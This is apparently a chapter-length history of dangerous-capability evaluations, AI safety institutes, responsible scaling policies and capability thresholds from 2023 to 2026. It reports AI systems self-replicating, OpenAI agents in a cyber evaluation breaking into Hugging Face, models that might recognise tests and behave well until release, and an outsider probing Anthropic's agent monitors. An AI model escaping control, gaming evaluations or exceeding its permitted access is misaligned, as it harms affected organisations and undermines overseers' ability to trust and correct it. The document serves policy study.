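- **Weapons acquisition:** getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, including biological weapons.
- **Long-horizon planning:** making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- **AI development:** building new AI systems, or making existing ones more dangerous.
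- **Situational awareness:** knowing that it is a model, and telling whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use.
- **Self-proliferation:** escaping its environment, earning money, buying computing power and running further AI systems.

ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation. Most of the other tests were still at an early stage or did not exist. One Google DeepMind project used a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

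Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Before releasing such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. The developer would not have to predict whether a terrorist will find the model, which nobody can test in a laboratory.

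Test results would influence decisions throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, the developer would test smaller models and try to forecast what the larger one could do. During the run, it would test the model regularly, and it might pause, change its methods or settle for a smaller model if the results were worrying. If the finished model passed, the developer would release it gradually and keep testing, since updates can add new abilities. Dangerous models would also need stronger security, such as isolated computers and a rule that two people must approve any change. The developer would report results to outsiders throughout.

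The developer's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would do the testing. The paper suggests that in "mature governance regimes", a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies made a set of voluntary promises to the Biden administration. They were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* reported. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised internal and external red teaming with "significant attention" to five subjects:

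- biological, chemical and radiological risks;
- cyber capabilities;
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems;
- the capacity of models to copy themselves;
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

They also promised to publish reports on important new models, including any dangerous-capability test results they could responsibly disclose. The promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, so they did not cover GPT-4.

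Of the items on this list, self-replication most clearly shows the AI safety community's influence. It appeared in a White House document four months after OpenAI reported ARC Evals' experiment. The list also included bias, which the British government left out of the Bletchley summit that autumn, so a government could adopt the network's tests without dropping the concerns of the network's critics.

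The main new element was the promise of outside testing. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that most of the companies already did internal red-teaming, but had never before all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety welcomed the testing of "dangerous capabilities" and hoped binding rules would follow. An analyst at the Center for a New American Security noted that testing for such a broad list would require very wide expertise (CNAS, 2023).

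The White House text does not oblige a company to delay a release or pause training because of any test result, although Shevlane and colleagues had considered such decisions the purpose of testing. A company could find that its model helps people make chemical weapons, report this in suitably general terms and release the model without breaking any of the commitments on testing.

### What the British and American institutes added

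Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce made testing a job for the government. In its first progress report, it said that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". In its second, it called for independent assessment of new models before and after release.

The Taskforce could not do this with AI researchers alone. Its advisory board included AI experts and senior people from Britain's national security community. *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, a forum post, lists Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, then director of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, among the members. The Taskforce's partners also came from several fields. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* names the AI safety nonprofits ARC Evals and Redwood Research, the biosecurity consultancy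 Gryphon Scientific, the computer security firm Trail of Bits and the defence research organisation RAND.

Security and biosecurity specialists had long experience of judging what helps an attacker, and some could use information that a nonprofit could not. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) suggest that access to other agencies' sensitive information may have been one of the institutes' advantages. Such access matters particularly for biological weapons. To judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, a tester must know which steps would-be attackers usually get wrong, and that knowledge would be dangerous to publish.

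In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before release. By May, according to its *Fourth progress report*, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use. A nonprofit with a few agents and a dozen tasks had shown that such tests were possible, and the institute now had the staff to run them regularly and had given other testers common tools.

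The United States announced its own institute in the same month as Britain, but put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Araujo and colleagues counted about a dozen staff and $10 million in funding at the US institute in 2024, compared with dozens of researchers and about £100 million until 2030 at the British one.

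In July 2024 the American institute published draft guidance for other organisations on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. The draft covered how to identify likely attackers, set limits on risk and prevent theft. METR, the nonprofit that had started testing models for dangerous capabilities, responded in September by asking for more advice on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities.

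In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after their release. In November the institute set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. These agencies brought expertise in nuclear, biological and cyber threats that the institute, as part of a standards body, lacked. The institute later became CAISI, with a narrower mandate.

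The institute model spread quickly among allies. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, though it planned to use other institutes' research rather than do its own. Britain and the United States agreed to make their work compatible, and Britain arranged to share expertise and exchange staff with Canada. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union launched an international network of institutes. Araujo and colleagues found that the three earliest institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, all made evaluations central to their plans, but as of October 2024 only the British one had published significant work on specific tests.

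Governments did not take over the whole of the 2023 agenda:

| Subject of testing | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | British institute, by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | acquiring or building weapons | biological, chemical and radiological risks | expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology |
| Cyberattack | finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, evading detection | finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, use in operations | helping with cyberattacks |
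| Acting without human control | self-proliferation, long-horizon planning | self-replication, use of tools, control of physical systems | acting as an agent in ways people might find hard to control |
| Influence over people | deception, persuasion, political strategy | not listed | not listed |
| AI development and situational awareness | both listed | not listed | not listed |
| Safeguards | an aim of alignment evaluations | sharing information on attempts to get round them | attempts to "jailbreak" a model into giving harmful answers |
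| Bias | left to existing evaluations | bias and discrimination | not listed |

Every version kept the tests for weapons and cyberattack, and governments already had agencies responsible for both. Tests for political strategy and situational awareness, for which no agency was clearly responsible, were dropped. This would be expected if officials took the parts that met an existing need. The network could still have dictated the agenda, since the originators had also listed weapons and cyberattack, but then the omissions would be hard to explain.

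The institutes also had no regulatory powers, so a developer could receive a worrying result from one and still release the model. Araujo and colleagues thought this lack of power had advantages, because a purely technical body could move fast and avoid political fights. They also thought companies gave the institutes access partly for fear of stricter rules if they refused.

### A British test in 2026

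One of the British institute's current evaluations, "The Last Ones", tests whether an AI agent can attack a company's computer network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulated network of several machines, in which the agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach the data, it has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal passwords or other credentials, move from machine to machine and figure out how unfamiliar software works.

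The full attack has 32 steps, which the institute groups into nine milestones. The agent gets the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, along with other specialised software. It makes five independent attempts with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. No model can process that much text at once, so the software summarises the earlier work to let the agent continue.

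The basic method has changed little since 2023. The agent still alternates between reasoning and acting, as GPT-4 did in ARC Evals' loop. The length of the tasks and the way testers score them have changed most. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials of autonomous replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps. Testers can't tell from a score of zero whether the next model will be close to succeeding. Scoring by milestones gives credit for partial progress, so the institute can see models approaching the full attack before any model completes it. Shevlane and colleagues had asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty for this reason.

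The large budget addresses a different weakness. An agent that fails after a short attempt may succeed if it can keep working, and a determined attacker would let it. The study of inference compute (the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training) reused the institute's results to examine how progress depends on the budget. A result without a stated budget is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

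### Objections to the tests

Critics and practitioners agree that these evaluations share a basic weakness: they can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a failed attempt may only mean that the testers didn't find the right instructions or tools. Shevlane and colleagues point out that researchers had GPT-3 for many months before they discovered how much step-by-step reasoning improved its performance. Kinniment and colleagues declined to treat their agents' failures as a limit on risk for much the same reason.

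Different testers can also reach different conclusions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged that o3-mini and Gemini posed minimal risk of self-replication when Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could do it. The team, from Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that they had followed the same evaluation protocol as the companies. ARC Evals had tested whether GPT-4 could find money and keep itself running as well as copy itself, so a system that can replicate may not be able to survive on its own. Still, a company's finding of "minimal risk" is hard to rely on when other researchers report self-replication in so many systems.

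Testers can partly address this by fine-tuning models, giving them better tools and allowing larger budgets, and by publishing their methods so that others can check the results. They have more trouble with the opposite problem, that an ability measured in a test may not lead to harm outside it. OpenAI's weapons testers assessed what GPT-4 could tell a would-be attacker, but not how likely anyone was to use it to plan an attack. An attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment, which are often hard to get.

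A second objection is that a model that recognises a test could behave well until release, and tests of behaviour alone would not reveal this. Shevlane and colleagues included situational awareness in their list partly for this reason. They compared developers who train models to pass safety tests with Volkswagen, whose cars produced low emissions only under test conditions. Even an honest developer could cause the problem by repeatedly discarding models that fail, since this favours any training method that teaches models to hide their faults.

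They suggested keeping some tests secret, putting models in situations designed to elicit misbehavior, and studying the models' internal workings as well as their answers, though none of these measures is conclusive.

Running a test can also cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly run test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident.

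In May 2024, three researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute raised different objections. According to a summary by Araujo and colleagues, they argued that developers can game red teaming and standard tests, that these methods don't adequately cover bias and fairness, and that testing a model in isolation shows little about its effects in a hospital or a benefits office. Shevlane and colleagues had already conceded much of the last point. They left out risks that depend mainly on social and economic forces, because a test of the model can't measure them.

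They replied that evaluations for bias already existed and that they wanted to add to them. Araujo and colleagues similarly argue that a small technical body works best with a narrow task, though they suggest that institutes publish their priorities and say what they will take up next. The American government did continue some of the other work, as its standards agency ran a separate programme on the risks and impacts of AI alongside its safety institute. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody funds both kinds of work. Where a government gives the new money and the experts' attention only to catastrophic risk, the critics' complaint stands, even if every test is sound.

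Some of the strongest doubts about dangerous-capability evaluations now come from the people who started them. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public. METR still runs such tests, and published a summary of one on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It now also reviews companies' own risk reports. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents internally, and found several new vulnerabilities.

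## Responsible scaling policies: from a nonprofit's proposal to company policy

In 2023 a company could release a model even after its own testers or outsiders got a worrying result. That September, ARC Evals proposed that companies give up some of this freedom in advance.

### The five components

The proposal, for which Paul Christiano supplied much of the content and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter helped with the wording, asks a developer to answer five sets of questions:

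- Limits: which findings about a model's dangerous abilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or may well be?
- Protections: which safeguards does the developer need in order to contain catastrophic risks?
- Evaluation: how will the developer catch early warning signs promptly?
- Response: if a model passes the limits and the developer can't improve its protections quickly, is it prepared to pause?
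- Accountability: how can outsiders check that the developer is keeping its commitments, and what stops it from changing the policy hastily or in secret?

Besides bioweapons, METR gave the example of a model capable of autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had tested for in GPT-4. Criminals or hostile states could turn such a model into a computer worm that spreads by deceiving people as well as exploiting software. If even a few people helped it, shutting it down might be impractical. A developer would test for this ability regularly. If it appeared before security was good enough, the developer would confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

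METR thought some abilities, such as automating AI research, might require protections that depend on scientific advances whose timing nobody can predict. An RSP could then commit the developer to pausing indefinitely. The exception for races would let a developer continue if rivals pressed ahead dangerously, but the developer would first have to exhaust other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

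Anthropic published the first RSP a week before the proposal appeared. It had developed its tests for autonomous replication in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Before it had a model at the third level, ASL-3, Anthropic would need security that made non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it would also need safeguards that expert red-teamers could not defeat. If its safety procedures fell behind its models, it would pause scaling or delay release.

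Christiano (2023) reviewed this first policy that October in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He liked that it named specific test results that would move a model to ASL-3, and he put the chance that this threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". He also liked that it required Anthropic to define ASL-4, and have its board approve the definition, before scaling past ASL-3. But he called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". Nobody had yet worked out how outsiders should audit the security measures, and Anthropic could change the policy just by publishing the change and getting its own board's approval.

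### Companies first, governments later

METR's proposal described RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves, "rather than designed for policymakers", and not as a substitute for regulation. That description seems to conflict with METR's hope that companies' practices, and the people who had carried them out, would become "immensely valuable resources" for later rules.

METR expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and companies would learn which tests and safeguards worked. Governments could draw on this experience for rules that require testing and restrict dangerous models. METR mentioned industry standards, outside audits, national laws and eventually treaties or conditional sanctions. It did not expect governments simply to copy RSPs, because outsiders would probably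 want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

The two statements are compatible, because ARC Evals was asking companies to adopt RSPs and wanted governments to learn from the results and go further. But the disclaimer about policymakers is in a paragraph that ARC Evals revised on 26 October 2023. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, preserves what appears to be the original opening. It calls RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward", promises tests that "aren't unduly burdensome", and does not include the disclaimer. Most of the critics who prompted the revision feared AI at least as much as ARC Evals did.

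### The dispute inside the community

Some people in the AI safety community wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful models immediately. To them, a policy that let companies continue until a test indicated danger looked like a substitute for that halt.

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who disclosed that he had helped draft its policy, replied in mid-October with *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argues that campaigners for a pause had no definite policy to offer. In his view, anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP.

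His plan depended on the difference between testing whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried and testing whether it would try. Developers could do the first reliably if they fine-tuned the model and did careful engineering, but nobody knew how to do the second reliably. Early RSPs would therefore rely on tests of ability and openly acknowledge that the other tests were missing. Governments would later make the policies compulsory. By the time a model might be able to take over from humans, its developer would have to show that it understood the model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden deception. A developer that couldn't do this would have to stop scaling and put its resources into research on understanding the model.

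Hubinger also made a political case for RSPs. He argued that companies find it easier to promise restraint over future models than to give up the profits from present ones. Once most companies have made the promise, a government has an obvious reason to impose it on the reckless minority. He thought an outright stop was not yet realistic. If one ever became possible, he expected it to take the form of an RSP with thresholds that developers could not meet.

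The replies under his post were sceptical. One commenter feared that policymakers would get too favourable an impression, because advocates described a strict ideal while the existing policy left its hardest parts for later. They also objected that ARC Evals had placed supporters of a moratorium at one extreme and itself in the pragmatic middle, arguing that a moratorium becomes less realistic each time a respected group calls it unrealistic. Another commenter wanted to drop "scaling" from the name because it implied that scaling would continue, just as a "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will.

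Critics who objected to calling a moratorium unrealistic came close to describing what Bachrach and Baratz call a nondecision. The moratorium was a rival proposal, and some of the people best placed to put it before governments promoted something milder. The community did consider it, though, and the critics got ARC Evals to change its text.

The most detailed critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), appeared on 25 October. It compared the five components with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation. Under that standard, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then looks systematically for risks, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and reduces them until they fall within the limit. An RSP starts from dangerous abilities and doesn't say what probability of catastrophe the company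 considers acceptable. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs that are expected to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years.

Without such a figure, simeon_c argued, nobody can tell whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic conceded in its ASL-3 security goal that a state might steal the weights at significant expense, but it had not estimated what would follow from such a theft. simeon_c also called the exception for races a "white knight clause that kills commitments", and proposed renaming RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and adding a warning to each that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

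Any such figure for AI in 2023 would have been largely guesswork. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* anticipates this objection by pointing to the nuclear industry of the 1970s, which estimated the probability of accidents that had hardly ever happened and improved its estimates with practice. The comparison is limited because engineers understood how a reactor works, while the post itself stresses that nobody understands large AI models in that way. But even if the estimates are poor, a stated limit is worth demanding because it shows outsiders how much risk the company has decided to impose on them.

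Two days later, Karnofsky (2023) set out his own position in *We're Not Ready*, after several people had asked whether he favoured a pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making AI more capable and on producing more hardware for large training runs. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the current path.

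But he expected a campaign for a pause to produce only a partial one, and was unsure whether that would help. Some countries might pause while researchers moved elsewhere. A temporary ban on large training runs might leave chip production and better algorithms untouched, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. According to *We're Not Ready*, RSPs could win over people who considered the risks remote or who mainly wanted the United States to stay ahead of other countries. He thought getting them to agree that some conditions would justify a pause would be very valuable. He also thought regulation would still be necessary, and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. One commenter replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause, so the compromise might concede too much.

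Christiano took much the same view as Karnofsky. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but conceded that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction could hardly call itself "responsible". He also said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he believed they made regulation harder.

Most of these writers agreed that AI was very dangerous and that voluntary promises were not enough. They disagreed about whether voluntary policies would make laws more likely, and whether companies would keep their promises once doing so became expensive. Events in the following years tested both predictions.

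### From Bletchley to Seoul

Governments took an early interest in RSPs. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October 2023, the day after ARC Evals revised its text, the government issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a non-binding paper on practices it hoped companies would consider. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembled the RSP. The paper also included practices with different origins, such as labelling AI-generated material and checking the data that goes into a model.

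In its submission for the summit, OpenAI used the term "Risk-Informed Development Policy" instead of "responsible scaling policy", arguing that a model can become much more capable without becoming much larger. OpenAI published its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, which bore out METR's forecast of a second adopter within months. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

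These first three adopters were also the three companies whose staff had joined Christiano in writing the May 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. Until governments intervened, adoption therefore closely followed ties to the people who first proposed these policies. But these companies were also building some of the most capable models, which gave them more reason than others to want such a policy, so the order of adoption fits either explanation.

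In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The commitments include all five of ARC Evals' components in some form, but let each company set its own thresholds.

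Four more companies joined later. The latest count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from December 2025, is twelve published frameworks:

- published by the time of the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind;
- published afterwards: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

Six signatories had published nothing by then, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

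### What the later adopters changed

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had fewer ties to the AI safety community than Anthropic did, and they published their frameworks around the Paris deadline. xAI released a draft at the same time and a final version in August 2025. The timing suggests that they were fulfilling a public promise to governments, and perhaps keeping up with competitors, so their adoption doesn't clearly show that they were persuaded. But the six companies that published nothing faced no penalty, so the pressure to publish can't have been very strong.

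Some later adopters left out parts of the original idea, including its promise to pause development. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that all of them describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Only nine set capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions for halting development. The four without such conditions are those of Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Naver.

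Some companies also disagreed with the originators about which risks belonged in such a policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Cohere declined to cover self-replication. Cohere argued publicly that studies of the danger lacked mature methods and clear theories of how harm would come about. Its framework instead covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outcomes, and Nvidia's includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. Both companies reintroduced a kind of harm that the British government had left out of the Bletchley agenda.

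Other companies added procedures from ordinary corporate management. Nvidia promised regular safety drills, Microsoft placed its framework under internal audit, and G42, an Emirati company, committed to annual external audits. By Shipan and Volden's rough test, this attention to detail is evidence against pure imitation. The companies seem instead to have adapted the idea to their own businesses, under some pressure to have a version of it.

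### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who did their study at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups:

- risk identification, such as whether the company looks for dangers that nobody has listed yet;
- risk analysis and evaluation, including how much risk the company will accept and which measurements should trigger action;
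- risk treatment, meaning security, safeguards against misuse and checks that these work;
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (both 18%), xAI and Nvidia (both 16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A framework that combined the best existing answer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

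Some of the low marks are due to the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they call the benchmark aspirational. The criteria come from a paper whose first author, Siméon Campos, is also a co-author of the study and almost certainly the critic who posted as simeon_c in 2023. The study therefore measures RSPs against the approach he had wanted instead. A company could follow all five of ARC Evals' components and still lose marks for never stating an acceptable level of risk.

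Some of the weaknesses would count against the companies by ARC Evals' standards too:

- Response: most frameworks qualify their promises to pause with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and leave the final decision to senior executives.
- Protections: the median score for measures against loss of control, the danger that most distinguished the AI safety community's agenda, was 6%.
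- Accountability: seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and no company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The companies did best at describing who decides whether a model goes ahead and by what procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Overall, these results suggest that the policies organise a company's deliberations fairly well but give outsiders little basis for predicting the outcome. Stelling and colleagues similarly conclude that the frameworks are better understood as tools for internal work on risk than as a means of holding companies to account.

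Closeness to the founding network doesn't predict the scores very well. The two highest-scoring companies have strong links to it, but Google DeepMind, which also had early links, scored slightly below Meta and G42. G42's score warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped write its framework. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it covered what companies did as well as what they promised in their frameworks.

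That difference matters because a company can publish a good framework and not follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the customary report on the model. The study would also have missed the opposite case, a company with careful internal practices and a vague framework.

### Revisions and the promise to pause

Karnofsky and Christiano presented the early policies as first attempts that would improve, but simeon_c doubted this and asked for evidence that any industry had substantially raised its standards within a few years without a series of accidents. Companies have revised their frameworks often, though not every revision strengthened the commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

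Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped its commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 named three internal councils to review decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also lets the company justify releasing a model because it adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. If several companies adopt that rule, each can lower its standards because another has. Neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

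Anthropic made the most important revision in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its RSP. The table compares that version with Anthropic's first policy, the second version of OpenAI's framework, and the framework of Meta, a later adopter.

| Component | Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) |
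|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | AI Safety Levels, with ASL-4 still to be defined | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds | whether a model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe scenario | capability thresholds remain |
| Protections | specified security and misuse safeguards for ASL-3 | safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | measures that depend on the level of risk | planned improvements in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |
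| Evaluation | tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power | results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group | experts help develop threat scenarios; monitoring continues after release | published "Risk Reports" |
| Response | pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | no release at High until safeguards are sufficient, but leadership may accept remaining risk | stop development if a critical risk can't be mitigated | no promise to pause alone |
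| Accountability | publication and board approval of changes | a board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | a leadership team decides, with outside experts "where relevant" | public reports and third-party audits |

Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. ARC Evals had allowed a developer to continue because of a race only as a last resort and if it admitted that its scaling was unsafe. Version 3.0 made the state of the race an ordinary consideration in deciding whether to pause. simeon_c had predicted something close to this when he objected to the white knight clause.

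Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the change, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. There is also a serious argument for the change. If a cautious company stops while its rivals continue, developers who care less about safety may end up with the most powerful models. ARC Evals had recognised this danger in 2023, as had Karnofsky in his warning about partial pauses. But the argument was available when Anthropic made its promise, so it can't by itself explain why the company withdrew it. By 2026, Anthropic had more to lose by keeping the promise.

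The other prediction turned out better for supporters of RSPs. The European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 both ask developers of the most capable models for such frameworks, so voluntary policies did not prevent legislation and in some respects supplied its text. The laws have in turn affected the policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in 2023, still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

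Companies did slow down in 2026, after an accident. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's new model, Astra, was approaching a critical threshold for cyberattack. The additional monitoring required about 20% extra computation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had paused some internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. It also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. These practices are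 much closer to what ARC Evals had asked for than most of the written frameworks are. OpenAI still makes these decisions itself, though its internal advisory group may review them and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

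## Capability thresholds and the use of training compute in their place

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 partly because its new model, Astra, was close to a level of ability the company had defined in writing sixteen months earlier. Setting a capability threshold like this is one of four steps. The developer describes a threat scenario, decides which ability would let a model make that scenario much more likely, tests for early signs of that ability, and promises specific safeguards if the ability appears.

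Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Later that year he sketched possible "tripwires", the AI abilities that would trigger a commitment.

Anthropic now uses the phrase to describe its original 2023 policy. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, also used it in a foreword to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), where he listed capability thresholds and if-then commitments among practical ways to prevent severe failures. The foreword shows that the vocabulary had reached the Indian government, but not that the government had adopted the policy.

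### A biological threshold, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains a typical capability threshold, the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the text.

In the threat scenario, terrorists without state support use a model to help them make a type of weapon that already exists, so attacks become more likely and more frequent.

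The level of ability follows from the scenario. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "novices", meaning people with a basic technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. If testers instead compared each model with the tools available on the day of the test, every new chatbot would raise the baseline, and no single model would seem to add much.

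OpenAI runs automated tests to get early warning. They cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, with tasks such as fixing problems in laboratory work and ordering ingredients online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. If the model reaches that score, experts can investigate further, for instance with trials in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

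If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The company can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch attackers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

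A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or that could make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. OpenAI's rule is to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's framework leaves a lot to judgement. It doesn't give a number for how much help is "meaningful", and the advisory group weighs all the evidence instead of relying on the scores. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It would have to find that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

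Early warning has proved especially hard. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in scale could take a model past a threshold. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, because existing techniques couldn't predict it with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also omitted basic methods of bringing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

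### What came from older fields

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, which match the danger of a pathogen with a fixed set of precautions. Laboratories handle harmless microbes on an open bench at level 1 and use sealed suits or cabinets for the deadliest viruses at level 4. An AI developer has to test a model to find out how dangerous it is, whereas a microbiologist usually knows which organism is being handled.

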